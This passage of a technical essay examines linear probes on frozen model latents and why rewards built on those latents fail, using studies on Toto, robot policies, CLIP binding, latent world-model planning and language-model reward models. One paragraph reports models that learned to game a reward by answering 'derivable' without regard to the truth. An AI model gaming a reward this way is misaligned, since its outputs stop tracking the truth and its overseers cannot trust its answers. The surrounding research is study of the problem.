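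A probe may also succeed because the concept is obvious in the input. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) checked for this in Toto, a network that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as request latency and disk usage. They trained linear probes on the frozen latents of Toto and of a copy with random weights, and they trained several other models directly on the raw input. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over the classes, and has a maximum of 1.

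| Label | Toto's latents | Best model on raw input | Untrained copy | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of metric | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

The baselines reveal differences between the last three rows, which otherwise look much alike. Toto makes the type of metric slightly easier to read than the raw input does, makes no difference for the domain, and does far worse on the number of variables. Mavani and colleagues also withheld whole combinations of labels from training. On those combinations, the probe for sampling interval still averaged 0.865, but the probe for type of metric averaged 0.258. The withheld sets differ in composition from the ordinary test sets, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the probe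 for type of metric clearly depended on familiar combinations.

Finally, scenes from the same recording can be so alike that a random split puts near-copies of the training scenes into the test set. The 176 sequences in AeroIntent come from only 22 flight programs, each shown with eight drone configurations. One of Su and Zhang's classifiers used only the position and size of the box around the drone. It classified the intent correctly 94.3% of the time when the training set included other versions of the same flight. When they kept all eight versions on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 40.8%, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the flights.

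### Success information in frozen robot policies

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, applied several of these controls to a concept close to what a reward needs. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It learns by imitating actions, and nothing in that training asks whether an attempt is going well. The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at tasks in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark, with 311,719 frames in all. They labelled frame $t$ of a successful attempt of length $T$ with

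$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

so that the label rises to 1 at the end, and gave every frame of a failed attempt a zero. Linear probes then predicted the label from frozen features.

Features from the vision-language-action model Pi0.5 explained 74% of the variance in the label on new attempts at familiar tasks and 55% on unfamiliar tasks. Task identity explained none of the variance and elapsed time about 3%, so neither alone accounts for the result. But a random projection, which involves no learning, explained 56% on familiar tasks and 39% on unfamiliar ones. The learned features therefore added only 18 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

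To rule out a shortcut that combines task and time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, with labels at least 0.2 apart. The main probe scored the frame with the higher label higher in 94% of 4,605 pairs, and ten probes averaged 92%. This is good evidence that the probes detect something about how the attempt is going. As a control, the researchers randomly swapped which frame counted as better and got 50%, but this is weak because any probe would get 50% on that test. Scoring the random projection on the same pairs would be more informative.

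The probes also don't carry over reliably to new tasks. On RobotWin, another benchmark, Pi0.5's features explained 87% of the variance for familiar tasks ($R^2 = 0.87$), but for unfamiliar tasks $R^2$ was −0.85, far worse than always predicting the average. A reward built this way could work very well on the tasks in its training data and still be useless on new ones.

The researchers also used a probe to choose among 16 movements sampled from Pi0.5. Success at pushing a plate rose to 44.3%, from 26.7% with the policy's default choice and 33.7% with a random one. But the selector first tried each movement in the simulator and used the simulator's reward and success signal alongside the probe, so the gain can't be attributed to the probe alone.

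### Concepts that a model holds but does not report

*FactoryBench* (2026) compares probes with a model's own answers. The benchmark tests language models on questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots. For the probing study, the researchers ran the benchmark's prompts through Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and saved its activations at every layer. They then trained linear probes to predict whether a recording contains a fault and which of six faults it is. They kept all recordings from an episode in either the training or the test data, and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data. They also asked the model both questions directly.

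| Accuracy | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on simple signal statistics | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| The model's own answer | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Random guess | 0.50 | 0.17 |

When asked whether there was a fault, the model always said yes, so it was right only in the 38% of episodes that were faulty. A linear probe could get the answer from the same model's activations, which places this failure after the representation. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled examples while the model had none, and because always answering "no" would have been right about 62% of the time.

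*FactoryBench* diagnoses a representational gap for the type of fault because a linear probe does no better on the trained model's activations than on an untrained copy's. This shows that pretraining added nothing a linear probe could find, but it doesn't establish a representational gap in the strict sense. The probe was right about half the time on a six-way question, so the activations contain at least some of the information, and *FactoryBench* itself cautions that a linear probe gives only a lower bound.

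An untrained baseline is the right comparison for measuring what training achieved, but it matters less for repairing a reward, because a reward head can use information whether it came from training or was already in the input. Someone who needs a fault detector could build an equally good one on the trained or the untrained network.

### When the probe finds nothing

Su and Zhang used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict radial velocity from five representations of the drone videos. On flight programs left out of training, the largest positive correlation between prediction and truth was 0.080. This null result does not by itself show that the representations lack radial velocity, because a weak probe or too small a sample could also produce it. Su and Zhang checked whether sample size could explain their result.

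They then estimated the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true correlation that their test would catch 80% of the time. For each candidate correlation, they simulated 200 data sets with the same structure of 22 programs and eight versions of each. They ran the significance test on each data set with 500 shuffles and counted the detections. After correction for seven comparisons, the detection rate reached 80% only at a correlation of 0.599, and it was zero at 0.080. The observed value is therefore consistent with either no signal or a signal too weak for this test to detect.

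The 176 sequences were equivalent to only about 31 independent ones, because eight versions of the same flight have similar radial velocities. The same applies to robot data, where thousands of frames may come from a few dozen attempts.

Su and Zhang checked their estimate of 0.599 by planting an artificial signal. When they gave the signal directly to the regression, the test detected it at least as often as the simulation predicted. At a correlation of 0.45, the test detected it 58% of the time, while the simulation predicted zero, so the estimate is cautious. They then added the same signal to a 512-number image representation before preprocessing. The test never detected it, even at a correlation of 0.79, because the preprocessing kept only the two directions in which the representation varied most and discarded the signal. Their null result is therefore evidence against a strong signal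 in those two directions, but it provides almost no evidence about any other kind of signal.

They also tested whether the videos contained enough information to recover radial velocity. A description of the flight path based on the simulator's position data for the same 16 frames correlated with radial velocity at 0.896. But the drone's apparent size in the images changed by only 0.26% on average over a clip, so the limit may lie in the camera rather than the encoder.

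### Linear probes and linear representations

A linear probe can succeed even when the concept is not one of the main directions in the latents. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this in a simulation where a network receives 256 cosine functions of two numbers and turns them into a vector. Even when the network's weights are random and untrained, a linear probe recovers both numbers almost perfectly once the vector has about 100 entries. This happens because a wide random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

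To tell the cases apart, they predict the latents from the concept instead of the concept from the latents. Their measure, reverse predictivity, is the share of the latents' variance that a linear function of the concept explains. It was about 0.2 for wide random networks and 0.99 for a network trained to output the two numbers with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe scored almost perfectly on both.

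DINOv3, a widely used image encoder, falls in between. On drawings of four people and two animals, a linear probe recovered their positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the latents, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on drawings in one visual style and tested them on another. With latents averaged over the image, the correlation between the predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

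Their results also show that a badly tuned baseline can make training look far more important than it is. The untrained copy reached an $R^2$ of 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a tuned penalty.

A concept that accounts for little of the latents' variance need not be a problem for a trained reward head, because the head can learn to pick out one direction and ignore the rest. A plain distance between latents can't do this.

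A linear probe can also fail to recover a concept that has its own direction in the latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studies superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than its latents have dimensions. Each active concept adds its own vector to the latent. The vectors can't all be at right angles, so a probe for one concept also picks up traces of others. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a nonlinear method can identify them. With a million concepts, 100 of them active, this takes roughly 920 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. The difference is large enough to matter, since a typical language model has about 4,000.

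A linear probe can hide this problem by relying on which concepts usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on scenes with concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, then tested them on scenes with 1 and 3. A probe can be perfect on the training combinations and still fail on the new one. A method that solves for the active concepts separately in each scene recovered them almost perfectly, so the information was present. But that method had been given the true vector for every concept, and when it had to learn the vectors from data, it worked only on a small scale. Under superposition, a linear probe's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing, and there may be no practical nonlinear probe to use instead.

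### A probe fitted once and a probe refitted

If the encoder or the data change, an old probe may stop working even though the latents still contain the concept. Mavani and colleagues fitted a probe to predict, from Toto's latents, the degree to which a group of measurements moves in the same direction. When they applied the probe unchanged to other data sets, it did worse than predicting the average. They point out that they would have to refit the probe to test whether Toto's latents for the new data contain this information.

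An unchanged probe can also show whether the concept is still encoded along the direction the probe reads. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a language model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Some of their rewards gave credit for answering "derivable" without a proof, and ten of the resulting models learned to give that answer almost regardless of the truth. A linear probe fitted before this training and left unchanged still ranked derivable cases above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the distinction survived along the same direction. Only the threshold needed adjusting, because the underivable cases' scores had moved up and the original cutoff now classed 55 to 98% of them as derivable.

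A refitted probe would have missed this shift, because it sets a new direction and cutoff each time. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Nabi (2026) in which a refitted probe stayed accurate through reinforcement learning while its direction rotated. A reward head has the same problem as the unchanged probe if it is fitted once and then used with an encoder that continues to train. If the unchanged probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, refitting the head should be enough.

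### What a pass and a fail say about the three gaps

A pass puts numbers on the gaps. Let $e_{\text{flex}}$ be the error of a flexible probe on deployment scenes and $e_{\mathcal V}$ the error of a probe from the same readout class as the reward head. Both use the reward's latents, and both predict the label that the reward should track. Apart from sampling error,

$$\text{representation gap} \le e_{\text{flex}} - E^*, \qquad \text{fitting gap} \ge E(\hat g) - e_{\mathcal V}$$

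Suppose a linear reward head errs on 40% of scenes and $E^*$ is zero. If a linear probe errs on 5%, the fitting gap is at least 0.35. If the linear probe errs on 30% and a flexible probe errs on 5%, the representation gap is still at most 0.05, but the fitting gap is only guaranteed to be at least 0.10. The other 0.25 could be a readout gap, or the fitting procedure could have missed a better linear head.

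Good probing data include many rare combinations by design, so the engineers should measure the error for each combination and weight it by how often it occurs in deployment. If a probe is wrong on 30% of hovering scenes and 2% of all others, and 20% of deployment scenes show hovering, its overall error is $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.076$. If a policy then learns to hover every time, the error rises to 0.30.

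There is some evidence that encoders support better play when a linear probe can predict rewards more accurately from their frozen latents. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) found that this tended to hold when they compared pretraining methods on nine Atari games in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. The result helps in choosing an encoder, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular reward head.

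A failed probe sets no limit on any of the gaps. It becomes evidence for a representation gap when a flexible probe also fails, the same procedure reliably detects planted signals of the relevant size, and probes with the same labels succeed on the raw input. Even then, the engineers need to check how the latents were processed before probing. Toto's poor score for the number of variables may not show a representation gap, even though models with access to the raw input scored 0.961. Mavani and colleagues averaged the latents over all the variables before probing them, and averaging can erase a count that the network kept. A reward that used the same averaged latents would have the same problem, and removing the averaging might fix it without any change to the encoder.

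## If a probe finds the concept, why can the reward still miss it?

A probe learns its own weights, so it can pick out whichever direction in the latents carries the concept. A reward often can't do this. It may be a fixed formula, such as a cosine or a distance, in which every direction counts whether or not it matters for the task. It may also be a trained readout whose form leads it to learn something else from the same examples.

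### Which colour belongs to which object

The simulated humanoid learned to kneel with CLIP's score as its reward. The score is the cosine between an image latent and a text latent. A picture of an orange square and a blue triangle should score higher with the caption "an orange square and a blue triangle" than with "a blue square and an orange triangle". This requires binding, which means matching attributes to objects. A model that cannot do this treats a picture or caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection of concepts.

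In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested binding on computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. The CLEVR scenes contain coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, while the PUG:SPAR scenes contain animals with unnatural colours or textures. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's position predicts its colour, so the researchers built PUG:SPARE without that shortcut.

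The researchers then froze CLIP and trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The cube probe, for example, predicted the cube's colour from the latent of the whole scene. The test scenes showed combinations of two coloured objects that never occurred in training.

| Dataset | CLIP's choice of caption | Probe on image latents | Probe on text latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
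| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A probe's accuracy must exceed 56%, not just the 12% expected from guessing one of eight colours, to be evidence that the latents bind colours to objects. If the latents revealed only which two colours were present, the probe would be right whenever the objects shared a colour, which happens one time in eight in CLEVR, and half the time otherwise. Its accuracy would then be $\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 56\%$.

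As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to recognise which colours an input contains, without linking the colours to objects. Probes on the resulting CLEVR latents scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The image score is fairly close to what a true bag of words allows. The text score is much higher, so the text encoder must have kept some of the pairing of colours with objects even though its training didn't require it, which makes it a poor bag of words. CLIP's own image latents score far higher than the image control.

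Another of their tests hides one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Only the sphere's pairing of colour and shape is new, since the other objects already include red things and spheres. A linear classifier on the image latents detected the red sphere with accuracy above 0.80 in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's score, given captions with and without the red sphere, stayed at chance.

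Knowing the colour of one object is enough to choose between the two captions. Using the image probes to do this would give the wrong caption for roughly 1 to 5% of scenes, so the representation gap is at most about that large. CLIP's score gives the wrong caption for 44 to 50%. Since the cosine has no parameters to fit, the difference is a readout gap.

For any one sentence, however, CLIP's score is a linear function of the normalised image latent. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats prompts as linear probes whose weights come from the text encoder. So a prompt has the same form as a trained probe, and it fails because its weights are wrong. Koishigarina and colleagues saw this in the weights of probes they trained on images and on text. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20, which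 means the two encoders store the pairing along largely unrelated directions.

### Repairing CLIP with a linear map

If the directions differ, a matrix that turns one set towards the other might be enough. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and inserted a matrix $A$ into the score:

$$s = z_{\text{image}}^{\top} A \, z_{\text{text}}$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing. Training then raises the score of each picture with its own caption and lowers its score with other captions, including ones with the colours swapped. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million weights in CLIP. On new combinations, caption-choice accuracy rose to 0.95 on CLEVR, 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The similarity between image and text probes rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

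They also trained a map on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared it with a version of CLIP in which other researchers had retrained every weight on COCO. In the ARO and SugarCrepe benchmarks, a model must pick the right caption from among altered ones.

| Test (accuracy) | CLIP | CLIP with linear map | CLIP retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
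| ARO, relations | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, naming one object | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

On the first four tests, the map achieves most of what retraining does. But a map fitted to binding makes CLIP worse at naming single objects (last row), so someone who uses one score as the reward for many tasks would need to check all of them again.

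A more serious limit is that the map did poorly on pairs missing from its training data. "Brown cube and red cylinder" may have been new in these tests, but brown cubes had appeared in training alongside other objects. On a data set that withheld some pairs, such as brown cubes, from training, the map scored 1.29%. It scored 94.3% once the researchers reshuffled the data so that every pair appeared in training. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) also criticises this kind of repair because its gains are brittle on unseen combinations.

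*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) offers an explanation. The latent of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each object. On PUG:SPARE, such sums explain 75 to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image latents, depending on how one estimates the vectors. A probe can find the vector for "red cube" because the scene's latent contains it, but there seems to be no simple rule for building that vector from "red" and "cube".

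To test whether CLIP combines colours and shapes by a rule, researchers trained networks to predict its latents from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted latents usually had the right colours and shapes, but for image encoders the pairings were right less than 20% of the time. If each pair has its own vector, a map that lines up the image and text vectors for red cubes and blue spheres may fail to line them up for brown cubes.

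Latents of this kind don't have to work that way. Uselis and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and these models could bind attributes in unseen objects if training covered enough different ones. With 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share seen in training from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

### Distances that rank plans badly

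A planner that minimises the distance to a goal latent has a similar problem. Suppose a latent consists of two numbers, the position of a ball and the brightness of the background, and the goal latent is $(0, 0)$. Plan A ends at $(0.1, 5)$ and plan B at $(0.9, 1)$. Plan A leaves the ball nine times closer to the goal, and a linear probe can read this from the first number. But the distances to the goal latent are about 5.0 for A and 1.3 for B, so the planner picks B.

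*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names two properties of latents, the first of which can hold without the second. Latents have information sufficiency if probes can recover the quantities that matter for the task. They have decision-metric alignment if, of any two plans, the one with the lower latent cost also has the lower real cost. Only the order of the costs matters, because the planner keeps the plans with the lowest latent costs and samples new ones around them.

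Their test of alignment, Plan-Real Spearman, uses 30 pairs of a start and a goal. For each pair, they draw 64 random action sequences. The world model computes a latent cost for each sequence, and a simulator runs the sequence to find how far from the goal it really ends. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the ranking by latent cost with the ranking by final distance. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The score is the average correlation over the 30 pairs.

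The researchers applied the test to variants of LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small world model that learns its encoder and predictor together. The task was PushT, in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. Three variants had extra heads during training only. One head predicted the action that led from one latent to the next, and another predicted the action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal. Every variant planned with the same squared distance.

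| Variant | Probe $R^2$ (state, action, goal action) | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90, 0.86, 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With next-action head | 0.89, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With both action heads and two others | 0.89, 0.88, 0.78 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| With both action heads | 0.90, 0.89, 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Each probe score differs by at most 0.03 between variants, yet success nearly doubles. Probe accuracy would therefore have been almost no help in choosing among these models.

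### What has to hold for distance to work

Wang and colleagues also derive conditions under which latent distance ranks plans correctly. Let $c_{\text{real}}$ be the distance between a plan's real final state and the goal state, and $c_{\text{lat}}$ the distance between the predicted final latent and the goal latent. They make two assumptions. The predicted final latent lies within $\epsilon$ of the latent that the encoder would produce for the real final state. And the encoder stretches every relevant distance by a factor of at least $\mu$ and at most $L$. Then

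$$\mu \, c_{\text{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\text{lat}} \;\le\; L \, c_{\text{real}} + \epsilon$$

The proof starts from the second assumption, by which the distance between the latent of the real final state and the goal latent is between $\mu \, c_{\text{real}}$ and $L \, c_{\text{real}}$. Replacing the real final state's latent with the predicted latent changes that distance by at most $\epsilon$, by the triangle inequality.

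A better plan $i$ is therefore guaranteed a lower cost than a worse plan $j$ if $\mu \, c_{\text{real}}^{(j)} > L \, c_{\text{real}}^{(i)} + 2\epsilon$. With perfect predictions and an encoder that stretches some distances three times as much as others, this guarantees the order only when one plan ends more than three times as far from the goal as the other. Plans that end almost equally far away have no guarantee. A probe's accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. The bound is only a sufficient condition, and the researchers did not estimate $\mu$, $L$ or $\epsilon$ for their models.

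Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated the encoder's contribution to planning errors from the predictor's. For two released world models, they ran the planners' candidate plans in the simulator. Then they ranked the candidates again with the same distance, using the latent of the image each plan actually produced instead of the predicted latent. They scored each ranking by regret, where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. For one of the models, regret in a maze task fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the error came from the predictions. On PushT it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even perfect predictions would hardly have helped, and the fault lay with the distance between latents.

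### Did the encoder or the cost need to change?

The results from Wang and colleagues show that good probe scores don't guarantee good planning, but they don't isolate a readout gap. The extra heads were removed before planning, but they had already changed the encoder, so the table compares four different sets of latents. A better cost on the original LeWM latents might not have reached 92.7%. An $R^2$ of 0.90 also leaves a tenth of the variance in the state unexplained, and precise pushing could depend on that tenth.

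Rank correlation doesn't explain all of the improvement either. Two variants with nearly equal correlations, 0.420 and 0.412, succeeded 64.0% and 92.7% of the time. This may be partly because the test uses random plans. Among the best candidates at the end of a search, the correlation was close to zero for every variant. Zhang and Li found something similar in their maze. After a wide search, the top-ranked plan succeeded 75.7% of the time and a randomly chosen finalist 76.9%, but the planner reached 91.0% when it could replan along the way. Success depends on the search and on replanning as well as on the cost.

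The size of the effect also depends on when in training it is measured. The success rates in the table come from a single training run per variant, after one pass through the data. After ten passes, the variant with both action heads reached 98.7%, while the published figure for LeWM is 96%.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) ran the cleaner experiment, replacing only the cost function and keeping the encoder and predictor frozen. In TwoRoom, an environment with two rooms joined by a door, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the latents with an $R^2$ of 0.992. But the original cost, squared latent distance, stopped growing once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and shrank beyond about 120 units, so moving away from a distant goal could lower it. Singh tried two replacements. One measures the distance between positions decoded by the probe. The other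 is a small network, trained only on the order of frames in recordings, that estimates how many steps separate two images.

| Cost | Correlation with real distance | Cost across the wall relative to same room | Success on distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.44 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

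The latents stayed the same, so the improvement from 26% to 98% reflects information in them that the old cost failed to use. The cost that tracks distance most accurately is not the best one. The middle column compares pairs of points equally far apart, and only the step estimate is higher when a wall separates them. Planning requires the length of the route, which is slightly different from what a position probe tests, however accurate the probe is.

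Mylonas and Spyropoulos checked their own environments similarly. They drew the ball at every permitted position and compared each image with the goal image, without using any predictions. Latent distance did not consistently follow the length of the route with either of their two pretrained encoders. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) lists several other projects that learn a cost function on top of a frozen world model, so this has become a common fix.

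With the weights that LeWM's developers released, decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but the step estimate reached only 34%. Singh traced this to the predictor. The step-estimating network had learned from latents of real images, but the planner gave it predicted latents, on which its error was 74% larger. Training on both kinds reduced the difference to 11%, and the 34% was measured after this correction. A linear readout seems less affected by inaccurate predictions than a flexible one. All these results come from one simple environment, with a single training run for each model.

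### Two rewards from one language model

Language models provide a case in which both readouts are trained. An explicit reward model adds a linear head to the latent $h_{x,y}$ that the network computes after reading a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. An implicit reward model has no head and uses the probability that the model itself assigns to the answer:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = u \cdot h_{x,y} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

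Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting models, on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers and with the same loss. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models remained right every time. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far less than chance, because they had learned to score the paraphrased disagreements higher.

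The mechanism is easiest to see with the latents held fixed. One training step on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ changes the explicit reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot (h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$$

A new answer gains reward if its latent aligns more with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. A paraphrase usually has a similar latent, so it gains reward too, even if it shares no words with the original.

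An implicit reward depends on an answer's exact words. A language model stores an output vector for every token (a word or part of a word) and compares it with the latent to compute the probability of what comes next. If all training answers are one token long, each training comparison moves only the output vectors of the two tokens it contains. Two tokens that never occur in training keep their old vectors, so their rewards stay exactly equal, and the accuracy on such pairs is 0.5 however good the latents are. With longer answers, a training step can push the reward of a paraphrase in the wrong direction, because the terms for differing tokens can be negative when the latents are similar.

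Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do badly because they must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised 99.3% correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, although they could not generate any correct cycles.

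The theory assumes fixed latents, but the experiments trained the whole networks, so the two kinds of model ended up with different latents. Explicit models also weren't always more accurate. After training on general chat data, their accuracy was higher on paraphrased and translated answers (0.665 versus 0.602) but lower on mathematics and code (0.621 versus 0.720).

In the one-token case, some choice of output vectors would rank the unseen tokens correctly, but training never reaches it. This is a fitting gap by the definitions used here, even though the form of the readout causes it. Changing the form can therefore remove an error that seems to come from too little data.

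### When no readout carries over

In all of these examples, somebody found a readout that worked, at least on familiar kinds of input. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a case in which nobody found one. A small transformer trained on synthetic questions about cause and effect sees observations and has to predict what would happen if someone set a variable to a given value. In some questions, a common cause makes the correlation misleading, but the model's answers still follow it.

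A small nonlinear probe on the model's latents distinguished families of these worlds with an AUROC of 0.962 (chance is 0.5), while a linear one reached only 0.70 to 0.74. When Xun tested the probe on a family left out of its training, the AUROC was 0.640, 0.658 or 0.366, depending on the family. On an outside benchmark of causal questions, it was between 0.022 and 0.292.

Scores that far below chance mean that the probe ranks the cases backwards. Reversing its output would turn 0.022 into 0.978, so the latents separate those cases, though possibly by a superficial feature such as wording. But knowing that the output needed reversing would require labels from the new benchmark. A reward built on this probe would look excellent in development and then favour the wrong cases on the new benchmark.

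### Does a readout gap count as an ontology mismatch?

The argument against counting this as a missing concept is that the repair is different. A matrix was enough for CLIP on familiar pairs, and a new cost function was enough in TwoRoom, so neither encoder needed retraining. Under the strict definition, the verdict also depends only on the latents and the situations, so swapping the head doesn't change it.

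If every possible readout is allowed, hardly any concept counts as missing. A camera image that shows the gap between hand and object "contains" the concept of holding in this sense, and so does the output of any encoder that scrambles the image without losing information. Few people would say that an image encoder with random weights has a concept of a red cube, yet when Uselis and colleagues trained probes on one, the probes identified objects with an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.96 for CLIP.

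Arbital's earlier diamond problem also supports this view. It is mostly about finding a concept that the machine's model already contains, which is much closer to a readout gap than to a representation gap.

The strict usage still seems better, because a missing concept and a badly fitted reward call for different work. But saying only that "the latents contain binding", though true of CLIP, would mislead someone whose robot will encounter a colour-object pair absent from training, such as a brown cube. It is more useful to specify the readout, the data used to fit it and the situations in which it worked. For example, a linear map on CLIP's text latents binds colours to objects when every pair occurs in training. On pairs absent from training, even fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on the same data scored only 0.25%, so the number of combinations covered in training may matter more than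 the choice between a new head and a new encoder.

Xun's case is harder to classify. The failed transfers are evidence against the readouts Xun tried, but another readout might still generalise. Until someone finds one, an engineer who has to build a reward on those latents is no better off than if the concept were missing.

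## Does the reward respond when the concept is changed inside the latents?

A probe shows what information can be read from the latents, but not whether the current reward depends on it. Engineers can test this by changing the concept in the latents, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes.

### Changing the scene or changing the latent

Engineers can change the scene itself. They photograph the robot's hand gripping a mug that stands on a table, then open the fingers slightly, without moving the hand, the mug or the camera, and take a second photograph. The encoder processes both pictures and the head scores both latents. If the reward stays the same, it doesn't respond to whether the hand is holding the mug in this scene, but the fault could be in the encoder or the head.

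The other option is to leave the picture alone and edit the latent before it reaches the head. The encoder doesn't process the edit, so if the reward doesn't respond, the cause must be the head or the edit itself.

The engineers can also compare the latents of the paired pictures directly, without using the reward. If the two latents are identical, the information about holding is missing for that pair. But even two photographs of an unchanged scene give slightly different latents, so the engineers have to compare the effect of opening the fingers with that background variation.

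Changing the scene can expose a wrong reward that looks right on all the available data. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward trained in a small grid world closely matched the true reward on transitions from that world. A map of the pixels that influenced its output suggested it had learned a different rule. The researchers tested this on hand-made transitions, where the learned reward differed significantly from the true reward. In a modified world, it would have drawn the agent towards an object that destroys the goal. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) automates part of this work by generating an alternative path from the same starting state, so that a person can compare the rewards for the two paths.

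It is harder to change only one thing in text. A language model asked to make an answer more formal may also correct its spelling, and a reward model may respond to the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by comparing the rewritten answer with a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, so that both texts contain the rewriter's unintended changes.

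### Three ways to edit a latent

Suppose the reward head is linear, $r = w \cdot z + b$, and a probe has found a unit vector $u$ along which the latents vary with the concept. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the latents of two paired scenes and $\mu$ the average latent. An activation swap replaces the part of $z_A$ along $u$ with the corresponding part of $z_B$. Concept erasure replaces it with the corresponding part of $\mu$, so it is the same for every scene. Concept dosing adds $\alpha u$ to a latent for a range of values of $\alpha$.

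| Edit | New latent | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | $z_A + (u \cdot (z_B - z_A))\,u$ | $(w \cdot u)\,(u \cdot (z_B - z_A))$ |
| Erasure | $z_A - (u \cdot (z_A - \mu))\,u$ | $-(w \cdot u)\,(u \cdot (z_A - \mu))$ |
| Dose | $z_A + \alpha u$ | $\alpha\,(w \cdot u)$ |

Every entry in the last column contains $w \cdot u$, the head's weight along the concept's direction. For a linear head, one can compute how each edit would change the reward without making the edit. Running the edits provides new information when the head has hidden layers, or when the engineers edit an earlier layer and let the rest of the network process the result.

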